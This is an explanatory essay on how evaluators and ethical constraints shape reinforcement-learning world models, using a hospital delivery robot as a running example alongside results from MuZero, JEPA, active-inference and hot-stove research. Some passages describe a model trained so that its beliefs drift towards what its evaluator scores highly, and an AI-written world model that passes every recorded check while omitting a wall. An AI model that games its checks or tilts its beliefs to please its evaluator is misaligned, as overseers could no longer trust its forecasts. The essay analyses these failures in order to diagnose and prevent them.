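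It may be possible to train a world model both to predict what matters to the evaluator and to reconstruct observations. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes MuZero models, trained on five games, with an additional network that reconstructs observations from the hidden states. These models played slightly better than ordinary MuZero in two board games, and results varied across three Atari games. Keeping the hidden states tied to observations need not make an agent play worse.

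### When a value-aware loss selects the wrong model

The value-aware loss compares two averages, but an agent can rarely compute them exactly. It usually draws one outcome from its model, takes one from recorded experience, and squares the difference between their values. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this shortcut can select the wrong model when the models are probabilistic.

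Suppose the hospital robot's model correctly predicts a 10% chance that someone steps out. A draw from the model and a draw from experience will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and each disagreement has a loss of 5² = 25, so the average loss is 4.5. A model that predicts nobody ever steps out will disagree with experience only 10% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. Training on this loss would therefore push the model to predict that the corridor is always clear.

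This resembles wishful thinking, but it happens because the loss contains an extra term, the variance of the values that the model predicts, and so favours models whose predictions vary less. If people stepped out on 90% of trips, the same loss would favour a model in which someone always steps out. Voelcker and colleagues remove the extra term by drawing several outcomes from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. For the robot, this lowers the correct model's loss from 4.5 to 2.25. The always-clear model's loss stays at 2.5 because its predictions do not vary, so the correct model now has the lower loss.

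MuZero's loss also trains the value function, which causes a further problem if the world model is probabilistic. On a trip when the corridor was clear, the model might predict a person stepping out. The loss then pulls the value of the predicted near-collision up towards the value of the clear corridor. This happens even if the model's probabilities are perfect. Subtracting the variance corrects the average value across outcomes but not the value of each state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with a standard method that starts from real states.

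The original MuZero avoids the variance problem because its model is deterministic and predicts a single hidden state for each action. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a deterministic model can predict the correct expected value one step ahead even in a random world. For the robot, the model could predict a hidden state with a value of 0.5 that corresponds to no real situation in the corridor. The value would be correct, but an ethical layer could not clearly determine from that state whether a person was present.

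In tests on 1,000 small random problems, the corrected loss made no difference when outcomes were almost certain, but it usually gave the most accurate values as outcomes became more random. In seven harder tasks, a simulated humanoid or dog had to learn to move. The correction clearly improved the humanoid's performance with a MuZero-style loss. It made less difference when the loss trained only the world model, and it helped the dog less than the humanoid. The humanoid made almost no progress without an additional loss for predicting the code of the next state, because value alone was too weak a signal for that task.

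### Distances that stand for value

Value can also enter training through the geometry of the model's codes. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the kind of world model LeCun proposed, an encoder turns each observation into a code and a predictor forecasts the next code. A planner often chooses the actions whose predicted final code is closest to the goal's code. This works only if nearby codes represent situations that are a few steps apart.

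Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that, in a robot's codes, the pharmacy is one unit east and the ward is two units north. A designer could stretch the east–west axis tenfold and adjust the predictor to match. The predictions would be just as accurate, but the pharmacy would now be ten units away, farther than the ward.

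One remedy is to leave the world model unchanged and train a critic on its codes. Sommer and Schilling tested this on a task where an agent had to use a doorway to move between rooms, so two places could be close together but separated by a wall. With one world model and a standard planner, using the critic instead of distance raised success from 84% to 100% for goals about 25 steps away, and from 13% to 73% for goals 100 steps away. With a second world model, success rose from 93% to 100% on the nearer goals but fell from 52% to 49% on the farther ones. An agent can therefore get much of the benefit of value without downward feedback, though not always.

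Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, change the encoder instead. They define the value of a state s for a goal g as minus the distance between their codes,

V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖,

and train the encoder E so that this matches the discounted cost of reaching the goal, where each step costs 1. In some versions they use a "quasi-distance", which can be longer in one direction than in the other. In the most successful designs, the encoder learns only from value, and the predictor then learns to forecast the resulting codes.

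They compared these designs on a room divided by a wall with a door, using small or large movements, and on a maze:

| Signal that trains the encoder | Wall, small movements | Wall, large movements | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with terms to keep codes varied | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value, as a distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value, as a quasi-distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Value, as a quasi-distance, plus prediction | 61% | 85% | 43% |

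Adding the prediction loss to the encoder's training made success less likely in all three settings. But the movements in these simulations had predictable results, and the agent's task was always to reach a place. Destrade and colleagues expect prediction to be more robust in random environments, where their method of learning value is biased. They think it may also produce more general codes.

*Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps both signals and controls where each one goes. It starts from LeWM, a JEPA-style model that learns only from prediction and a term that keeps its codes varied. It adds an evaluator that scores the whole predicted path, not just its end. The evaluator learns to rank an expert's path above the same path paired with the wrong goal, a version with noise added along the way, and the agent's own failed attempts.

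The comparisons with wrong goals and noisy paths train both the evaluator and the encoder, while those with failed attempts train only the evaluator. The predictor learns only from what happened next and receives no gradient from either kind of comparison. The average success rate over four simulated tasks rose from 85.8% to 93.5%.

To separate the effects, Huang and colleagues also ran the new model with the path evaluator switched off during planning, and average success was 89.0%. About 3 points of the improvement therefore came from changes to the model's codes, and the other 4.5 from better scoring of plans. On one task, though, success without the path evaluator fell from 86% to 84%. In a two-room task, the original encoder attended mostly to the agent, while the new encoder also attended to the dividing wall and the edges of the doorway. On a real robot arm, success rose from 10 to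 14 out of 20 trials, which is too few to draw firm conclusions.

At the other extreme, *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) trains the encoder and the predictor on value alone. The target is a discounted count of the steps between a recorded state and a later state chosen as the goal. When Hu and Xu trained the model to predict codes instead, its prediction error fell by a factor between ten and a hundred million, but success did not improve on any of four tasks. Success fell from 78% to 28% on one manipulation task and from 79% to zero on another.

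The fall to zero is weaker evidence about prediction than it seems, because the encoder had collapsed to codes that were trivial to predict, and this version lacked the safeguards that JEPA models use against collapse. VPFlow also beat other planning systems by a wide margin, but part of its lead came from its action search method. When Hu and Xu replaced that method with a standard search, average success over 30 datasets fell from 52% to 10%.

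These designs differ mainly in what they allow each part of the world model to learn from:

| Design | What trains the encoder | What trains the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | reward, value, policy | reward, value, policy |
| Dreamer | observations, reward | observations, reward |
| Value-guided JEPA (best version) | value | next code |
| Traj-LeWM | next code, preferences between paths | next code |
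| VPFlow | value | value |

Keeping value out of the predictor gives only partial protection. The predictor can forecast only the differences that the encoder records, so if the encoder gives open and closed doors the same code, even a perfect predictor will never forecast an open door.

### The open door

The danger model has no value error, but only for the scores in use when it was trained. Suppose the hospital's ethics committee later decides that the robot should not pass an open door, because it disturbs patients, and the ethical layer starts to score that situation at −1. The corridor's true worth is now

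0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.1.

The danger model gives zero probability to an open door, so the robot still computes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5.

At first nobody would notice, because the slow route is worth 0.6 and the robot takes it anyway. But if building work lowers the slow route's value to 0.3, the robot will return to the corridor and lose 0.4 on each trip. With the door model, which the value-aware loss rejected, the robot would value the corridor at 0.65 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.15 and stay on the slow route.

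The ethical layer has the right scores in this example, and the world model causes the whole error of 0.6. Testing the model again with the old scores would not reveal the fault, because its value error under those scores is still zero. Correcting the scores would not help either. The robot has to relearn how often doors are open. If its encoder has merged the two kinds of empty corridor, the robot must first learn to distinguish them, and until it does, the ethical layer cannot respond to an open door even when the robot is in front of one.

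Changing the task would have the same effect as changing the ethics. With a model trained only on deliveries, the robot might be unable to report open doors at night if the hospital asked it to.

### Training on more than one evaluator

Supporters of value equivalence can reply that the robot's mistake was to train on a single set of scores. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. With enough of them, only the true model remains, provided the agent can represent it.

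Suppose the robot had trained from the start on two evaluators, one that scores an open door at +1 and one that scores it at −1. A model with probabilities a for an empty corridor, b for an open door and c for a person would have to satisfy

a + b − 4c = 0.5,
a − b − 4c = −0.1,
a + b + c = 1.

The only solution is the true one, a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. But a second evaluator that scored a person at −6 and both kinds of empty corridor at +1 would add no information about doors. Grimm and colleagues show more generally that a value function adds nothing if it is a weighted sum of the ones already in use.

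*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the reply. The paper studies agents that have no explicit world model and learn only Q-values, which estimate the long-run value of each action in each state. Its method, P-learning, searches for the world model that would make an agent's Q-values consistent with the agent's rewards and policy. If an action can have only N outcomes and the researcher knows which ones, N − 1 goals are enough to identify their true probabilities from exact Q-values. Two goals are therefore enough for the robot's three outcomes. The result holds for "generic" goals, meaning almost any goals picked at random.

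In practice, a few goals may be enough for an agent to learn an accurate world model. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a two-jointed arm to four positions and then extracted a world model from its Q-values. The Q-values had a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching a target speed, although the agent had trained only to reach positions. Learning values can therefore teach an agent more about the world than its tasks require.

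These results do not fully remove the worry about the open door, because the arm's movements were deterministic, which makes a model much easier to recover. A simulated maze with random teleporting needed 20 goals. Varying the robot's behaviour would not replace varying its scores. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with only one reward function, even Q-values for every policy and discount rate fail to identify the model in some environments with as few as four states.

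Real scores are also not generic, because a designer gives two situations the same score when the difference between them seems not to matter. Blind spots form at these ties. Adding small random amounts to the scores would break the ties but give only a weak signal. For example, if a second evaluator scored the open door at 0.99 instead of 1, the true value of the corridor would change by only 0.003. A robot whose value estimates were wrong by that much could still miss the door entirely.

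The choice of evaluators therefore determines what it means for a model to be accurate. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should declare the policies, value functions and outcomes for which they intend a model to be reliable. They found that researchers working on video-generating world models have recently often judged them by how realistic the video looks, and have run into objective mismatch again without using the tests that earlier researchers developed for it. In the hospital example, such a declaration would show the committee that nobody had checked the robot's model against a rule about doors, so they would know to test the model before introducing such a rule.

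### Valence as an axis of concepts

Human concepts may form under a similar influence. In *Valence & Beliefs*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes valence as a signal of how good or bad a thought seems. He argues that this signal helps control which thoughts and plans a person pursues, and that it is also a kind of sense data, which the brain's world model learns to predict along with sights and sounds.

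The second role affects how people group things into concepts. Byrnes treats concepts as clusters of similar things, and valence as one of the axes on which the brain measures similarity. The concept "bird" depends little on valence, since people can like one bird and dislike another, but "pest", "roadblock" and "contamination" depend on it heavily. A fallen tree and a missing signature look nothing alike, and people group them as roadblocks only because both obstruct what someone wants.

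Byrnes concludes that this probably evolved for a good reason. Brains build world models mainly to make decisions, so it makes sense to group things by what matters to a decision. The drawback is that people find it hard to describe the world separately from how they feel about it. Two people who feel differently about religion may use the same word for different clusters, and then argue as though they were disagreeing about facts.

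His account is a theory of how the brain works, supported more by everyday examples than by experiments. It also differs from MuZero because valence is only one of many signals that the brain learns to predict. A person who has no feelings about an open door can still see that it is open. Similarly, a robot whose model had to predict both camera images and scores might group an open door with other harmless sights, but it would still have the information to separate them when the ethics committee changed the rule.

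## How evaluation chooses the experience the model learns from

A world model that learns to predict everything a robot's camera records cannot learn about open doors if the robot never drives past one. The evaluator can cause this gap without being part of the training loss, because it influences what the camera records.

A prediction loss is an average over experience. Let d(s, a) be the share of the agent's experience in which it took action a in situation s. The loss is then

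L(M) = −Σ d(s, a) × E_T[log M(s′ | s, a)],

summed over all situations and actions, where s′ is the situation that followed. The formula contains no score. But d depends on what the agent does, and the evaluator and the ethical layer direct what it does. Where d is zero, the model can predict anything without changing its loss. Where d is small, a model of limited capacity has little to gain from being accurate.

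The evaluator influences d when it chooses the robot's route, directs attention to part of a scene, or picks which memories to replay during training. An ethical layer can set d to zero for a whole class of actions. Selecting experience by place leaves the model untrained on other places, but selecting it by outcome can also make the model wrong about places it has plenty of data on.

Replaying some memories more often than others can bias the model's forecasts. Suppose the robot has stored 100 trips down the first corridor, ten of them with an incident, and replays each incident four times as often as a clear trip because incidents matter more. In the replayed data, 40 of every 130 trips contain an incident, so the model minimises its prediction loss by forecasting a 31% chance of an incident instead of the 10% in the stored trips. Giving each replayed incident a quarter of the weight in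 the loss would restore the 10%. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, gives Dreamer's world model one set of replay priorities and its policy and critic another, because the memories that best improve a policy may not be the ones that best train a model.

### The attention loophole

People seldom believe something merely because it would be nice. Someone who hopes their wallet is full of cash stops expecting it to be once they open it and see that it isn't. Byrnes uses this example in *Valence & Beliefs* to argue that the brain's world model learns from errors in predicting sensory input, and that desires can't override those errors. But desires control movement and voluntary attention, and through them they control what the senses take in.

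Suppose a person wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. Wanting to believe it isn't enough, but the person can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories, and avoid thinking about how those stories were found. The world model learns from the stories as it would from any others, and the person comes to sincerely believe that socialists tend to be violent. Every story may be true, but the search selected them by outcome, as the robot's replay did, so they are almost no evidence of how often socialists are violent.

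The selection need not be deliberate. People learn that reading a good argument against a belief can make them doubt it. If the doubt would be unpleasant, the prospect of reading the argument becomes unpleasant too, and they put it off. Byrnes thinks the same thing happens when people look for flaws in their own plans, because the thought of failure makes them want to stop looking. Organisations avoid this by appointing a separate "red team" whose members want to find flaws in the plan.

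He expects less of this bias where a false belief soon hurts the person who holds it. Few people fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they would get wet, but a false belief about politics can last for years at no personal cost. The hospital robot is corrected quickly only when its forecast is too low, because it then enters the corridor and people keep stepping out until the forecast rises. When its forecast is too high, it goes another way and meets nothing that would contradict it.

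### The hot-stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this asymmetry the hot-stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one. Denrell and March explored whether ordinary learning from experience could produce the caution and resistance to change that observers usually attribute instead to character or culture.

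The hospital now opens a second corridor, where people step out on only 5% of trips. With the usual scores it is worth 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75, so the robot should use it. The robot begins with a Beta(1, 19) prior, which is equivalent to having already seen one incident in 20 trips. After n trips with k incidents, its forecast is

(1 + k) / (20 + n).

The first forecast is therefore 5%, which happens to be correct. The robot stops using the corridor once its forecast exceeds 8%, because the slow route then scores higher.

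If someone steps out on the first trip, the forecast rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. If the first incident comes on the fourth trip, the forecast is 2/24, or 8.3%. On the fifth trip it would be exactly 8%, and the robot would carry on. An incident in any of the first four trips therefore closes the corridor for good, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

This figure is a minimum. A robot that gets through its first four trips will still stop if it has had two incidents by its 17th. By then about 30% of robots have stopped, and each loses 0.15 a trip for as long as it stays away.

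The robot started with a correct prior, updated it correctly, and reached the best forecast available from the trips it made. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* argues that in anxious people, avoidance slows the correction of a false belief but does not explain how the belief grew. The robot's forecast likewise stays where it was when the robot stopped. Raising it further would take some other mechanism, such as a gradient that acts directly on the belief.

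A stricter ethical layer makes the trap more common. Suppose the layer vetoes the corridor whenever the forecast exceeds a fixed limit:

| Highest forecast the layer allows | Earliest way to lose the corridor | Robots shut out in that way |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | two incidents in the first 9 trips | 7.1% |
| 8% | one incident in the first 4 trips | 18.5% |
| 6% | one incident in the first 13 trips | 48.7% |

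The true risk of 5% is acceptable under all three limits. A limit below 5% would keep the robot out of the corridor from the first morning, and its forecast would remain the designer's guess. Harsher scores have the same effect as a stricter veto, so improving the evaluator can make the agent's world model less accurate. If the hospital rescores an incident from −4 to −6, the forecast at which the two routes break even falls from 8% to 5.7%, and at least 51% of robots end up shut out of a corridor that is still worth 0.65.

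The effect occurs even when the learner only partly avoids an option. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner's expected final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners finish below zero, because ten new results dilute a good start more than one new result dilutes a bad start.

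Denrell also proves that ideal Bayesian learners show no bias on average. If the hospital had many corridors whose risks varied as the prior assumes, the robots' forecasts would still average 5%, because some robots would be avoiding corridors that really were dangerous. But when payoffs and prior are both normally distributed, and a good first impression leads to a larger sample, most of these learners underestimate the expected payoff. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so it persists in an agent that has stopped sampling.

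### The same pattern in people and simulated agents

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook had 88 students play BeanFest, a computer game in which they had to survive by eating beans. A good bean added ten units of energy, a bad one took ten away, and players saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. When asked afterward to classify the beans, players got 77% of the bad ones right but only 61% of the good ones. They had learned over time to avoid bad beans, but they ate no more good ones at the end than at the start. After further experiments, Fazio and colleagues attributed the gap in learning to players gaining information only by eating.

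Experiments by Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, published in February 2026 as *The road not taken*, suggest that the effect is stronger when people are trying to avoid something bad. Participants were given two bags with the same mix of coloured balls. The first 16 draws, 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, were meant to suggest a difference that didn't exist. Participants then chose freely between the bags. The false impression did not last when a draw could win points or nothing, but there were signs that it lasted when a draw could lose points or nothing, in both participants' choices and their later estimates. An ethical layer concerned with harm puts a robot in the second situation, where it is trying to avoid bad outcomes.

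Balloch's simulated agents had to reach a goal in a maze with lava across the shortest path. At first, an agent that stepped on the lava lost a point and its attempt ended. The lava then became safe but looked the same, and the agent Dreamer never found the shortcut. In the reverse test, where safe lava became harmful, Dreamer adapted fully. It learned by the same method in both tests, but its usual route crossed the changed lava only in the reverse test. Some of the exploration methods that Balloch tested on a similar problem found the new shortcut, so the failure is not inevitable.

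### A perfect test score and a missing wall

A world model can also look flawless because its tests don't cover the cases where it is wrong. Some researchers now have a language model write the world model as a computer program, which a planner then uses to search for good actions. They accept the program if it reproduces a sample of recorded movements. Aguilar Martín examined how much that test proves in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026).

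One of the test problems was a cart on a track, with a small reward to the left and a large one to the right. A wall blocked the way to the large reward. The language model received the equations of motion with no mention of the wall, plus 40 recordings of the cart moving at random. The same recordings served as the test. If a random run touches the wall with probability r, then N independent runs all miss it with probability

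(1 − r)^N.

With r = 1.14% and N = 40, the probability that a sample contains no contact with the wall is 63%. In practice, 20 of 40 independent samples contained none. All 20 programs written from those samples matched every recorded movement but left out the wall.

The planner then drove the cart into the wall in every episode, whereas random movement touched the wall about once in 88 runs. The program predicted that the cart would coast through to the large reward, so the planner kept choosing the same plan until time ran out. With a hand-written model that lacked the wall, the planner earned an average of 0.02, compared with 17.77 with the true dynamics. A stricter tolerance in the test would not have helped, because the program was exactly right everywhere except at the wall.

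When the sample included the wall, the GPT-5 models in this cart experiment always worked out the correct rule. When the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, none of 156 attempts recovered it, even though the recordings included contacts. The models needed the right experience in both cases, but it was enough only in the simpler one.

When a veto keeps a robot out of a corridor, r is zero for everything that happens there, so the chance of missing an error there is 1, no matter how many of its own trips the robot uses as a test.

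Choosing better tests can matter more than running more of them. In an earlier study, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), Aguilar Martín built a small game in which a faulty model passed all 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games, then lost every game it was used to play. Replacing one random game with one played by a trusted planner exposed four errors. However, this method requires a planner that is already good enough to trust.

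Another repair leaves the program unchanged. After the cart hits something the model did not predict, the planner marks the position and cuts short any imagined path that crosses it. One contact was enough in all 11 versions of the cart problem and a similar pendulum problem. The method failed in 7 of 20 episodes at the hardest setting with the two-dimensional obstacle. It also has the hot-stove problem, since a cart that avoids the marked position would not discover that someone had removed the wall.

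### Ways to obtain the missing experience

The most direct remedy is an exploration budget, which makes the robot try the avoided corridor now and then. A robot shut out after its first trip needs only four clear trips to bring its forecast back down to 8%, and in the second corridor it has an 81% chance of getting them. If the robot used one trip in 50 to check the first corridor, where the risk is 10%, it would lose 0.1 points each time, or 0.002 points a trip on average, while a robot wrongly shut out of the second corridor loses 0.15 points a trip.

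However, the average doesn't show that the people in the corridor bear the risk so that the robot can learn. Four trial trips carry an 18.5% chance of another incident if the true risk is 5% per trip, and a 59% chance if it is 20%. There is good reason for an ethical layer to block these trips, and a designer who overrides it should at least send the robot slowly or with an escort. Such trips are safer but less informative about normal ones.

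Observation avoids most of this risk. While the robot takes the slow route, a camera in the corridor could count how often people step into the path it would have taken. The camera could not record how people behave when a robot is coming, and a forecast that changes behaviour can change the outcome it predicts. But the count would correct a simple error about traffic without exposing anyone to the robot.

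Simulation is safer still, provided that the simulator uses outside data that the robot lacks. If a robot that forecasts a 9.5% chance of an incident per trip simulates a thousand trips using its own world model, it will see about 95 incidents and conclude that its forecast was right.

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, obtained such data by letting a robot arm play. They note that video world models for robots usually learn from human demonstrations of successful tasks, and that models trained this way tend to "hallucinate success", for instance by showing the arm pick up an object it would have missed. In PlayWorld, one AI model proposes tasks, another attempts them, and the arm can run for up to eight hours without supervision. When models were trained on six hours of either demonstrations or play, play reduced a measure of visual error on missed grasps from 0.080 to 0.066,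 while the error on successful grasps barely changed (0.084 against 0.082). With 30 hours of play, the model's predicted success rates for 18 control policies correlated at 0.88 with the real ones.

Data from people playing freely with the objects gave the worst predictions of how policies would perform, so variety alone did not explain the gain. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) raises a similar concern that, if a model is accurate mainly where it has data, expert recordings of one task might be the worst material for helping a weak learner, which will get into situations that experts avoid. PlayWorld also kept the arm within conservative joint and workspace limits, which made unattended play feasible but meant the model could learn little about what lies beyond them.

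Designers can also reweight data they already have. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where data were scarce. The 20 tasks with the most data supplied 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Sampling every task equally improved predictions on held-out recordings from those tasks without extra data or computation. But reweighting adds no new experience, and it did not improve predictions on ten new tasks, where the model remained far worse than a rule that repeats the last image.

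For the new tasks, Hansen and Wang tried several ways of collecting 50 recordings per task. One used a curiosity reward, which sends the agent where its predictions are likely to be poor. The agent decodes a predicted code into an image, re-encodes the image, and treats a large change in the code as a sign of error. They divided this signal by the amount of movement in the scene, because busy scenes otherwise looked more uncertain than they were.

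| Data used to adapt the model | Average task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

A curious agent reached about 90% of the expert score without an expert. Training on random data gave a lower score than adding no new data. Each score rests on only three trials per task, so small differences mean little. A curious robot in a hospital would need limits, because the places it can't predict may be the ones where people are most exposed to harm.

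A designer can reward the agent only for information relevant to the task, as *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) does. The agent then spends less effort on irrelevant details such as noticeboards and leaves on trees. But this reintroduces the evaluator's blind spots into the data. A robot that explores only what affects deliveries has no reason to look at open doors, even if the ethics committee later needs information about them.

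Training a policy to seek high scores can show where to collect data. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), researchers trained policies to exploit errors in a robot's world model or reward model, then gathered real data where the policies had earned implausibly high scores. They repeated this seven times for a humanoid robot that had to pick up a box. The method would quickly find a missing wall, because a model that omits a wall predicts scores that are too high. It would not reopen the second corridor, because seeking high scores steers a policy away from places the model underrates. Finding that kind of error takes a camera or a deliberate trip.

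## When beliefs are trained to please the evaluator

A camera in the corridor would not help a robot whose training rewarded it for believing that the corridor was clear. *Reward Is Not Enough*, by Steven Byrnes, illustrates this kind of training with a thought experiment. A designer rebuilds the brain of a man named Ned so that one rule trains all of it: when something very bad happens, adjust every connection to make that bad signal less likely in similar situations. Ned is camping in the outback when a scuttling noise wakes him. He looks and sees a huge spider charging at him.

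The rule now makes Ned less keen to camp in the outback, as the designer intended. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Keeping his eyes shut restricts what he can learn, much as avoiding a corridor does for the robot. Failing to recognise the spider is worse, because he can be wrong even when he looks straight at it. The rule reinforces all these changes because any of them would have spared him the fright.

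This is wishful thinking, in which beliefs move towards what the evaluator scores highly instead of towards the evidence. Byrnes thinks that low-level perception is mostly unaffected. For example, people don't keep seeing cash in an empty wallet. An essay in Asterisk on his theory adds that the brain systems that generate reward have their own largely innate visual system, so they can detect some threats without relying on what the cortex has learned to see. The hospital robot's evaluator has no such second source, so if the world model stops forecasting people, the evaluator can't penalise plans for their effects on them.

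### The exponential tilt

The size of the effect can be worked out. Let p be the belief that the evidence supports and V(s) the evaluator's score for outcome s. Suppose that training selects the belief q that maximises

E_q[V] − λ × KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = Σ q(s) log(q(s)/p(s)).

The first term is the score the agent expects if it believes q. The second penalizes departures from the evidence. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two beliefs agree and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

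At the best q, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot improve the total. This means that V(s) − λ log(q(s)/p(s)) must have the same value for every outcome. Rearranging gives

q(s) = p(s) × exp(V(s)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each outcome's probability grows or shrinks exponentially with its score, so the result is known as an exponential tilt.

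For the hospital robot, a clear corridor scores +1 and an incident scores −4. The chance of an incident, based on the evidence, is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The tilt multiplies those odds by exp(−5/λ). With λ = 2.5, the multiplier is exp(−2), about 0.135, so the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.015. The robot now believes that people step out on 1.5% of trips. It values the corridor at 0.93 and chooses it over the slow route, which is worth 0.6, but the corridor's true average is only 0.5.

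| λ | Belief that a person steps out | Computed value of the corridor | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (evidence only) | 10% | 0.50 | slow |
| 25 | 8.3% | 0.58 | slow |
| 10 | 6.3% | 0.68 | corridor |
| 5 | 3.9% | 0.80 | corridor |
| 2.5 | 1.5% | 0.93 | corridor |
| 1 | 0.07% | 1.00 | corridor |

The robot starts to choose badly once λ drops below about 20, where the tilt has moved its forecast by only two percentage points.

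The lower the evaluator scores an outcome, the harder training pushes down the robot's belief that it will happen. If the hospital rescores an incident from −4 to −6, the corridor's true value falls from 0.5 to 0.3. But with λ still at 2.5, the robot's belief in an incident falls to 0.7%, and the computed value rises to 0.95. An ethical layer that vetoed any route with an incident forecast above 5% would let the robot through with either score.

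More data would not necessarily help either. The tilt multiplies the odds by 0.135 whether the 10% estimate comes from a hundred trips or a million. If a neural network learned from an ordinary logarithmic prediction loss and a score gradient together, the penalty would be KL(p‖q), with the two beliefs swapped, and the bias would be slightly smaller. With the same λ, the forecast would settle at 3.4%, which is still low enough to send the robot down the corridor. The robot would keep making that forecast even though it met people on 10% of trips, because the score gradient would offset the correction from each incident. The bias would fade only if the weight on prediction grew as the data accumulated.

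Value-aware training also uses the evaluator's scores, but it doesn't reward a model for predicting high scores. Its squared loss is the same for forecasts of 1.5% and 18.5%, whereas the tilt strongly favors 1.5%. A designer can therefore check for wishful thinking by looking at whether a model's errors lean towards high scores. If they do, the evaluator has probably been training the beliefs.

### Assuming that the plan succeeds

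Some planning methods compute a tilted belief on purpose. In control as inference, an agent chooses actions by assuming that it will behave optimally and inferring which actions fit that assumption. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) sets out the mathematics. The method adds a variable that marks a step as optimal, with likelihood exp(reward). By Bayes' rule, conditioning on that variable multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(reward), which is the tilt with λ = 1.

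For the robot, this gives the 0.07% in the last row of the table. That is a reasonable estimate of the chance that someone stepped out, given that the trip was a success, but it is badly wrong as a forecast for tomorrow morning.

Millidge and colleagues describe the usual safeguard. The designer requires the agent's beliefs about what follows an action to match its model of the environment, so that only its choice of actions can shift towards reward. Without this requirement, the method tends to produce risk-seeking behaviour, because the agent assumes it can alter the environment's dynamics to avoid bad outcomes. With the requirement in place, the robot compares 0.5 with 0.6 and takes the slow route.

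### Active inference

Active inference, a neuroscience theory developed by Karl Friston and others, joins beliefs and preferences more closely. An agent has a generative model of how hidden states of the world cause its observations. It perceives, learns and acts by reducing measures of mismatch called free energy. It needs no separate reward function, because the designer writes its preferences into the model as prior expectations. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) made the prior probability of an outcome proportional to the exponential of its utility. In their simulated game, the good outcome had a utility of 4 and the bad one −4, so the agent's prior probability for the good outcome was e⁸, or about 3,000, times that for the bad one.

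Taken as a forecast, that would be extreme wishful thinking, and simple versions of the theory do have this problem. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021), a survey, points out that in the basic version a robot's estimate of its own state is biased towards the desired state unless it is already there. Suppose a robot's sensors put it 10 metres from the ward, its goal is to be 0 metres away, and it trusts its sensors four times as much as its goal. It will estimate its distance as the weighted average, 8 metres. It then moves to make its sensations match its expectations, and the bias shrinks to zero as it reaches the ward.

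According to *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019), one setting of the weights produces an agent that estimates its situation accurately but doesn't act, while at the opposite setting the agent may disregard its senses and pursue only its desires.

Later formulations keep preferences out of perception by applying them only to future observations. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, extends the agent's model over a planning horizon and adds preferred observations only for those future steps. In the kind of planner that Sajid and colleagues describe, the agent estimates its present state from what it observes, predicts the outcomes of each plan, and compares them with its preferences. It also rates a plan higher for the information it would provide. The prediction and the preference are separate distributions,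 so the hospital robot could forecast incidents on 10% of trips while preferring almost none.

The robot might still take the corridor. If its preferences are proportional to the exponentials of its scores, they assign a probability of 59.6% to a clear corridor, 40% to a slow delivery and 0.4% to an incident. The corridor's predicted outcomes diverge from these preferences by 0.69 and the slow route's by 0.92, so the robot chooses the corridor. It is trying to match a spread of outcomes, and a plan with an uncertain result comes closer to one. Sajid and colleagues point out more generally that matching a distribution is a different aim from maximising reward. If every score were multiplied by four, the robot would switch back to the slow route. Its forecast is correct in both cases, so a bad choice by such an agent is not in itself a sign of a corrupted belief.

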